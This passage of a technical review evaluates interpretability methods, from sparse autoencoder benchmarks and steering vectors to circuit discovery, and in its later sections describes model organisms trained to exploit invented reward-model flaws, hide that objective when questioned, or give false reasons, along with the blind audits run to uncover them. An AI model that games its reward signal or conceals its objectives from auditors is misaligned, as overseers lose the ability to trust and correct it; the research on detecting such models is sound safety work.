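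These features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active at a time on average. Most belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" requires "animal" and rules out "bird". Other features are correlated, and the most frequent are hundreds of times more common than the rarest. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on 200 million samples and compared three scores:

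- explained variance, which is 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)
- the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction in the best overall way and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs
- F1, which measures how well each SAE direction detects its closest true feature

Explained variance, which can be measured without ground truth, was a poor way to rank the SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one direction at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 directions must each reconstruct the activations on their own, had the highest MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. Reducing the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, raised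 the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs but lowered their MCC and F1, apparently because these SAEs used the accidental overlap to improve the fit.

The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the true labels. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted an SAE direction as active whenever its coefficient was above zero. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many directions as there were features, which rewards mixing several features into one direction. The narrow width was deliberate, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well.

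Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the benchmark a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction has little chance of working on a language model. This seems right only if the artificial data are no harder than a language model's activations in other respects. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has.

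A similar trade-off appears in a real model, though. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied how many directions a TopK SAE could use per input on GPT-2. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error of their widest SAEs from 1.35 to 0.89, but it also lowered the average probability that a rare direction stayed active after the text was paraphrased, from 0.645 to 0.497. Some rare directions may legitimately track wording that the paraphrase removed, but that alone wouldn't explain why the limit made such a difference.

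### How much an SAE can score without learning the directions

Korznikov and colleagues couldn't count recovered features on real activations, so they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the coefficients, and a decoder, which holds the directions. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they kept each direction's cosine similarity to a random direction at 0.8 or higher. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. The table gives results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

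| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most informative direction classifies texts, for example by language or sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing copies coefficients from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

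Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across their models and SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training can also move "nearly random" directions partway toward true features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that point. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces this maximum to 0.31, and the causal editing score still fell only to 0.68. So an SAE can score well without finding the right directions, even if trained SAEs do learn something more.

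Small gaps in these scores may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reran tests on a single SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one direction, the scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was likely to be more than noise. The gap between trained and random directions in the table is 0.03, although those figures are averages over three seeds.

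The same paper tested the benchmarks on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, using 35 trained SAEs and the oracle built from the true features. In one benchmark, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. They then remove the SAE directions most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten directions, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. When 500 directions were removed, the score's correlation with MCC was −0.64, so SAEs with better directions tended to score worse.

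Another benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few directions damages the probe for one category more than the probes for related categories. Its correlation with MCC was −0.03 at the standard setting. Sparse probing correlated much better, at 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room for. But when it used 16 directions to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it can identify a bad SAE but can't rank the good ones. Automated interpretability ratings and causal editing remain unchecked, because artificial activations come with no text to describe and no language model to edit.

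### Whose features count

A low score against a list of known features may mean that the list is wrong. For example, the board-game models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black. A list that labelled pieces by colour would have marked correct directions as failures on half the moves. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions with White to move, where the two descriptions agree.

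Choosing between single pieces and arrangements of pieces is harder. Karvonen describes an SAE direction that indicates a white knight on f3 and, when strongly active, also a black bishop on g4. Chess experts remember realistic arrangements much better than random ones, so a model might also store arrangements as units. In that case, an SAE that faithfully recovered the model's features would have coverage well below 1, and nobody knows what the maximum should be.

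Zhang (2026), a master's thesis on 6×6 Othello, started instead from the learned features and scored each by how well a decision tree could predict it from a list of game properties. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features from one method had an F1 above 0.99. This scoring gives credit for combinations of listed properties, but a feature that tracks something not on the list still gets a low score, a problem that artificial activations avoid only because no network produced them.

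One reply is to test disputed features by intervention. If a chess model uses "knight on f3", removing that information should make it stop predicting the knight's moves without changing its other predictions. Karvonen points out that researchers have made accurate interventions of this kind using directions found by linear probes, which is good evidence that individual squares belong on the list. It is less clear whether the chess model represents more abstract properties, such as a fork (one piece attacking two at once).

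Coverage can't replace this test, because it measures only how a direction's activity varies with a property. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such observations do not in general determine what an intervention will do. In one of its examples, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it has no effect.

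For a network whose weights are available, they instead estimate the effect as the average of

Δ(*h*) · ∇*F*(*h*)

over inputs, where Δ(*h*) is the change to the activations *h* and ∇*F*(*h*) is the gradient of the output. They compared this with predictions from linear probes on four language models and eleven tasks. When removing a single SAE direction changed the output, the gradient predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, and the probes in 17–35%. The low figure for the probes partly reflects the scoring, which counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for any direction that was active only on earlier ones.

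The difference also affects which directions a researcher would pick. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the SAE direction ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. On held-out prompts, however, directions selected by gradient also had larger effects on average than those selected by correlation.

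The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. Steering with five times a direction's largest observed activation put the estimate off by more than half for most directions, so an intervention has to be tested at the size of interest. Each test also covers only a feature that someone has already proposed, so it can show that "knight on f3" belongs on the list of features but not that the list is complete.

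## Checking whether results from small models hold in language models

Researchers test interpretability methods on maze agents, planted circuits and artificial activations mainly because they want to use those methods on language models. The argument from one to the other has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovered the truth in a small model.
2. The large model is like the small one in every respect that affects whether the method works.
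3. Therefore, the method will recover the truth in the large model.

Experiments on small models support only the first premise. The second is harder to support because nobody has a complete list of the respects that matter, though at least six could.

| Respect | Small test models | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | Usually one | Very many, which share components |
| Superposition | Little or none in compiled networks | Probably a lot |
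| Redundancy | Designers can train spare pathways away | Several pathways can often produce the same answer |
| Candidate goals | A short list, such as cheese or corner | No agreed list |
| Form of the goal | A place or object on a grid | Often nothing with a location |
| Source of the goal | The reward in training | Training and the prompt together |

A difference between small models and language models matters only if the interpretability method depends on it. Mini and colleagues found channel 55 by moving the cheese and watching which activations moved with it. This works when the goal has a position and the network's channels preserve the layout of the maze. It wouldn't work for a goal like "give answers the user will approve of", which has no position. Interchange interventions don't need the goal to have a position, but they need pairs of inputs that differ in the goal and in little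 else. For many goals a language model might have, it is unclear what those inputs would be.

### A language model in a gridworld

One way to test the second premise is to keep the simple world and change only the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read each grid as text, with one token per square, reasoned in words and then chose a move. The prompt specified which square to reach. The researchers recorded 3,000 runs on grids that ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to mazes without loops.

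The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that had learned to go to the top right corner would do much worse after a rotation, so this model does not seem to have a fixed place as its goal.

The model did pursue something the prompt hadn't asked for. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. With the door removed and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 97% of all moves were optimal, so wrong moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. In an open grid, a random wrong move might also bring the model closer to the key half the time. Another test has a clearer baseline.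 It used grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, so a model with no bias towards keys and no other reason to prefer a route would pick up the key about half the time. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but the researchers could trace that habit to a reward they had written. A list of candidate goals based on GPT-OSS-20B's prompt would not have included collecting keys.

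The researchers then tried to decode the model's map of the grid. They recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason and trained probes to predict what was on each square. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 70–75% of the time. Linear probes, which had worked well on the Sokoban agent, reached only 20–39%.

The map was also blurred. The larger probe usually labelled the right square (high recall) but gave the same label to other squares (low precision), as Arghal and colleagues report:

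| | 7×7 | 11×11 | 15×15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal: recall | 99% | 83% | 87% |
| Goal: precision | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Agent: recall | 100% | 85% | 72% |
| Agent: precision | 20% | 21% | 12% |

The probe labels an average of about 3 squares as "goal" on the smallest grids and 12 on the largest (recall divided by precision, since each grid has one goal). The single most probable square was the true goal in 80% of cases at 7×7 and 20% at 15×15. Even on the largest grids, that square was on average less than two steps from the goal. Since the prompt contains the whole grid, the map shows that the model carries some of this information forward to later tokens, not that it inferred anything. Running the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much of the map depends on training.

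After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to decode. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, recall for the goal from 83% to 56%, and precision for the goal from 15% to 4%. But a decoder trained to predict the model's moves improved from 41.5% to 66.5% on the next move. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning, though it still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. So what a probe finds depends on whether researchers apply it before or after the reasoning, and they can't use the maze agents to decide which is better because those agents don't reason in words.

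Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map, which they take as a sign that many errors came from inaccurate beliefs rather than the lack of a goal. They may be right, but with only four possible moves, and often two good ones, an inaccurate map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the real grid also accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%).

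Interventions gave weaker results than probes. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced all layers, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the kind of tokens the probes had read did not work. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about the mechanism.

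In the maze agent, changing one number in one layer often redirected the mouse. The structure of the two networks probably explains much of the difference. The maze network's later layers receive information about the maze only through the layer that contains channel 55. A transformer can attend to the grid in its prompt at every layer and from every later token, so an edit in one place leaves the correct position available in many others.

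### The record of steering

Steering has a longer record in language models. In 2023, Turner and other researchers steered GPT-2 with vectors made in the same way as the cheese vector, but from contrasting prompts instead of mazes. Most later studies test a version called contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in activations over many pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair end with different answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour.

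Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. On average, steering moved the model's answers in the intended direction, but it moved them the opposite way on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had found the same problem in two models in 2024. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, and the effects shrank when the prompt included extra instructions for or against the behaviour. Mini and colleagues could have missed such reversals in the maze agent, because they summarised the effect of the cheese vector as a median over 100 mazes, which can hide reversals in a minority of mazes.

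Braun and colleagues can partly predict which behaviours will be difficult to steer by comparing each pair's difference in activations with the average difference. Steering had a larger effect and backfired less often when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. There was a hint of this in the maze experiments, where a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place, and there was no single direction for "cheese". A researcher can measure how well the differences agree in the large model before steering it, which is better than assuming it resembles a small one.

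Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector is the model's own representation of a behaviour. Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from the same examples with seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between two of them was sometimes as low as 0.07, or nearly perpendicular.

Steering can also damage other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7–8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard tests within a limit, then tried that setting on new questions. A setting passed if, with 95% confidence, the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and no test score fell by more than the limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5%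 of settings passed, rising to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with 5.

The first of these figures is low partly because the tests are small. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a test with 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The standard error of the net change is √(0.04/1,500), or about 0.5 percentage points, which puts the lower confidence bound about 1 point below the estimate. This harmless setting would fail the strictest limit about half the time. However, Raj also found that settings within the limit could damage abilities the three tests didn't cover, and that their effects on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free text. A maze agent has few other abilities to damage, so experiments on it couldn't have measured this harm.

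The vectors outperformed random and label-shuffled ones in Raj's controls, so their direction matters, but they may not be the best way to change behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method made a model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects. They applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, so some might do better at other layers. Still, the pattern was similar in the maze agent, where putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit to the activations.

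### Ranking circuit-discovery methods on planted and pretrained models

Researchers have scored the same circuit discovery methods on a small transformer with a known circuit and on language models. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used Gupta and colleagues' procedure to train a new six-layer transformer with a planted circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. They also ran the methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the same task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

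On the planted circuit, they scored each method by its AUC over the true edges. The pretrained models have no list of true edges, so there they measured faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for a contrasting input. *N* is the whole network, *C* keeps only the circuit, and ∅ replaces everything. When *f* = 1, the circuit's preference is as strong as the whole network's. Mueller and colleagues calculated *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured the area between the resulting curve and 1. An area of 0 is best.

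The table shows results for some of the methods on the task about Mary and John. One version of EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the two inputs, and the other averages them over points between the activations in each layer. Information flow routes involve no intervention and keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Exact patching replaces what each edge carries and measures the effect.

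| Method | Planted circuit: AUC | GPT-2 small: area | Qwen-2.5: area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

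Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG (inputs) to be the best method overall on the pretrained models, where information flow routes did poorly. The two methods have the same score on the planted circuit, so a researcher who relied on that score would have no reason to prefer either.

The strangest result came from exact patching, which had the best score on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that it tests each edge alone. But fewer examples should mostly add noise and push the AUC towards 0.5. Its AUC was 0.28, and reversing its ranking would give 0.72. This means the method tended to rank planted edges below the others, and nobody has explained why.

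Ten methods have scores on all three networks. Their ranking on the planted network has a rank correlation of about 0 with their ranking on GPT-2 and 0.65 with their ranking on Qwen, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings on the two pretrained models correlate at only 0.47, mostly because of one method, exact patching. Without it, they correlate at 0.89, while the planted network's ranking correlates at 0.35 with GPT-2's and 0.58 with Qwen's.

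The planted network may still be representative, because the two scores measure different things. One counts true edges, and the other measures faithfulness, which can rank a worse circuit above a better one. The tests on pretrained models also replaced activations with those from other inputs, which favours methods that use the same replacement in their search. This probably explains much of the poor result for EAP with averages. Measuring the faithfulness area on the planted network too would help identify the cause of the disagreement. If the methods then ranked as they do on GPT-2, the cause would be the difference in scores; otherwise, it would more likely be the networks themselves.

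*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight newer methods that teams submitted to a competition based on *MIB*. Some improved on the earlier scores for pretrained models, for example by combining several methods or by dropping edges whose effect changes sign between samples. None of them has a score on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they find more of the true edges.

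Results for features carry over better. Linear probes trained on the right answers beat SAEs on board games and artificial activations, and supervised methods also beat SAEs in *MIB*. For example, Mueller and colleagues looked for where Gemma-2 represents the position of the correct answer in a science question. Swapping directions learned from labelled interventions had the predicted effect 76% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selected ordinary units in the layer and 54% for SAE features. In pretrained models, though, researchers have to guess which variables the model uses. No method found a clear "carry the one" variable for addition in Gemma-2, and the model may not have one.

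### Whether failure on a small model rules a method out

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't recover accurate circuits in these networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Each network has only one small circuit, so a method that fails there should do worse on a network with thousands. On this view, the benchmark can rule methods out even if it can't show that they will work.

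The argument holds only if the small network is easier in every respect that affects the method. Exact patching seems to be a counterexample, though GPT-2 small is itself a small language model and the method did badly on Qwen-2.5. Plain EAP may be another. It scored far below EAP-IG on Gupta and colleagues' 16 main networks, perhaps because those networks have small gradients. On Mueller and colleagues' planted network, it scored 0.73, between the two versions of EAP-IG. That result comes from only one network, but it suggests that plain EAP did badly earlier partly because of the particular networks Gupta and colleagues used.

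Gupta and colleagues make an exception for SAEs because the InterpBench networks have so few features. An SAE that failed on InterpBench could still work on a language model, which has far more features to learn from. The diversity hypothesis gives another reason for caution. If it is correct, a network trained on a narrow task may have few interpretable features for any method to find.

Researchers can more easily defend a weaker claim, that a method's failure on a small model counts against it if the cause is also present in language models. They can look for the cause by changing the test network. For example, to check the explanation for plain EAP's failure, they could train a network with the same circuit and ordinary gradients. If EAP then finds the circuit, the original test network caused the earlier failure. If EAP still fails, researchers have more reason to expect problems in a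 language model.

### More realistic test models

Supporters of planted circuits can reply that the remaining problem is at least well defined. When the answer is known, the main task is to make the test model realistic enough, whereas without a known answer a researcher has to consider every way a method could mislead. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in each network, and planting variables in particular directions instead of in whole attention heads.

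Researchers still have to trade realism against certainty about the mechanism, and they don't understand ordinary language models in enough detail to say when a test model is realistic.

Biologists face a similar problem when they use flies or mice to learn about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several views of why this is justified. Levy and Currie regard the animals as specimens, and argue that scientists extrapolate from them using background knowledge, such as common ancestry and mechanisms that evolution has conserved. The closest equivalents for neural networks are probably a shared architecture and a shared way of training. Maze agents and language models both learn by gradient descent, but their architectures differ. A compiled transformer has a language model's basic architecture but was not trained. Maze agents may therefore be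 better than compiled transformers for learning what training tends to produce, but worse for learning how a method handles attention heads.

Other philosophers, including Sartori, think of model organisms as representations of their targets. Sartori argues that general reasons for using a species as a model can't justify a particular claim about another species. Each claim needs its own account of which property of the model corresponds to which property of the target. By this argument, evidence that a steering vector changes behaviour on average doesn't support the claim that it rarely backfires.

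A stand-in only has to resemble its target in the processes that matter for the study. Bolker objects that scientists can't be sure which processes those are, so there are "unknown unknowns". Laboratory breeding adds to the problem by removing natural variation, which makes experiments easier to repeat but can make the animals less representative. For this reason, some biomedical researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again.

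Researchers could treat planted networks the same way, adding spare copies of a mechanism, components shared between tasks and occasional errors one at a time, and recording when each method starts to fail. Nemati's work on animal behaviour suggests a limit to this approach. Making laboratory conditions more natural requires new kinds of standardisation, which also shape what the animals can do. Similarly, a more realistic planted network would contain only the complications its designers thought to add. A pretrained language model already has the complications they would miss, so some researchers plant the known answer in one instead.

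## Planting a hidden objective in a language model and trying to recover it

To run the same kind of test in a language model, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model to have a behaviour or objective they chose, and check on new inputs that the training worked. They then train the model not to reveal this when asked, and give it to investigators who don't know what was planted. They score the test by how much of the planted behaviour or objective the investigators recover. Researchers call a model made this way for study a model organism, and the investigation an audit.

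### Training a model to exploit its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to score answers. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a general tendency to exploit such flaws in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

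The researchers invented 52 flaws. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The training had three stages:

1. Haiku trained on documents that another language model had written, such as paper abstracts and company memos, which report the flaws as research findings. This stage did not reward exploiting them.
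2. Haiku learned to imitate answers that exploit 47 of the flaws. The researchers removed conversations in which any of the other five could have come up.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded Haiku for exploiting the same 47 flaws, using a simulated reward model that had them.

One of the 47 flaws served to keep the objective hidden. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training errors might affect the model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to extract the objective.

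After this training, Haiku might have had 47 separate habits and no general objective. To check, Marks and colleagues measured how often it exploited the five flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, as a share of the conversations where it could. Training on the documents alone hardly changed this rate, but the later stages raised it substantially. The rate was much lower when the researchers ran the later stages without the documents.

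The researchers also tested reward-model flaws that Haiku first encountered in the prompt. The prompt contained several news articles and a question about one of them. Another article reported, for example, that reward models give higher ratings to answers with blocks of code. The researchers measured how often Haiku added a needless block of code, and compared this with how often it did so when the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. A model that simply followed any preference mentioned in the prompt would add code equally often in both cases. Haiku showed almost no difference before the exploitation training, but the difference grew during it.

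### Four blind teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the reward model's flaws and explain that the model was exploiting such flaws when it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five that training had never rewarded.

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text, and about one in 10,000 of them came from the invented documents. The fourth team could only chat with the model. The table shows how long each team took to find the invented flaws.

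| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's only researcher ran the model on a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most, and for this feature those texts included the invented documents.

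Team 2 listed strange behaviours, then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to exploit a flaw. The team examined similar features and then ran the model on a list of the behaviours. The eighth most active feature was about reward-model flaws.

Team 3 used prefilling, writing the start of the model's answers and letting the model continue. These openings looked like private notes about what not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the flaws. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it accidentally found a document through the name of an invented person, which appeared in several places.

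Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Team 3 never used the weights, so the main difference in access between it and Team 4 was the training data. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of the training data than of SAEs.

The teams' times are also hard to compare. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, which Marks and colleagues split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes while most of the others were asleep. With only four teams, which differed in size and background, one quick researcher can account for much of the difference in their times.

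### What SAEs added to a search of the data

To see whether Team 1 had needed an SAE, Marks and colleagues tried a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to find the texts closest in meaning to a query. They entered Team 1's sentence, and the 20th result was one of the invented documents. An investigator could therefore have solved the game with little effort and without running the audited model. The result also means that Team 1's feature may have responded only to the topic of the sentence, and not to anything the model was hiding.

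Search usually failed when the query was an example of a behaviour, such as a recipe with unsuitable chocolate, rather than a description of it, but SAE features still led to the documents. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 SAE features were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them were about reward-model flaws. Search can't be used this way because the marker has no content to search for.

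These results show what an SAE can find, but they do not show that a blind investigator would have found the same thing. The researchers already knew the answer, and they chose to examine the marker after noticing that one of the two features was often active there. They had also trained the SAE on text that included the invented documents.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later method that relies less on the training data. It trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On Marks and colleagues' model, auditing agents with these descriptions found the root cause more often than agents without them, in some cases with no access to the training data. Most attempts still failed. Dubach (2026) puts the success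 rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines, in the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

### Repeating the experiment on an open model

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's weights, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but replaced the second and third stages with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred answer was the one that exploited more flaws.

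This raised exploitation of the five held-out flaws. Training the model only to imitate the better answers lowered it, perhaps because the researchers had failed to remove some conversations in which the answer could have exploited a held-out flaw but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model not to exploit that flaw.

The evidence for a general objective is weaker than for Haiku. When an article in the prompt introduced a new preference, the Llama model adopted it only slightly more often if the article attributed it to reward models, and the margins of error largely overlapped. For Haiku, this gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may have learned to exploit the flaws in its documents and little else.

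Two simple audits that had partly worked on Haiku failed on Llama. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. On Haiku, they revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On Llama, the rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained to keep the flaws secret.

An SAE gave a possible lead, although it wasn't trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker responded both to the documents and to the model exploiting a flaw, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimals. In the original Llama, this feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so its response to decimals may have little to do with reward models, though its response to film recommendations is harder to explain that way.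 Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a blind audit, so they don't know whether an investigator would have understood the feature.

### Planting an exact rule

An investigator's answer is easier to score when the planted behaviour is an exact rule. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to answer yes or no based on ten named fields. In one of three scenarios, the fields describe a car and the question is whether to buy it.

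Each model learned its own random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 2 might check whether the car is new, then compare its price with one threshold for new cars and another for used ones. A tree of depth *d* uses exactly *d* of the ten fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

They also controlled what the models' explanations revealed. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason that named unrelated fields, and a third to give no reason.

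The investigator, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage predicted correctly, averaged over depths and scenarios, with margins of error of about 2 points.

| Added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
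| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a tree-searching program replaces GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The only tools that helped consistently were the gradients, which measure how sensitive the yes-or-no decision is to each field, and relevance patching, a modified version of the same calculation. When the models gave true reasons, asking them for the reason worked better than any tool. The logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into the words they would predict, made almost no difference. This may partly reflect how Zhong and colleagues trained the models, since *How to Train Your Model Organism*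 (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that retraining some of them changed how well the logit lens worked.

Accuracy depended heavily on depth, which the averages don't show. Without a tool or stated reasons, the investigator correctly predicted 94% of answers at depth 1 and 57% at depth 4, where no method exceeded 61%. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, and ten examples give little information about most of the thresholds. Relevance patching still helped the investigator name the right fields at that depth, with an F1 score of 57%, compared with 34% for the examples alone.

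Zhong and colleagues also examined the importance score each tool gave to each field. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, so they reflected what the task was about and hardly anything about how the model decided.

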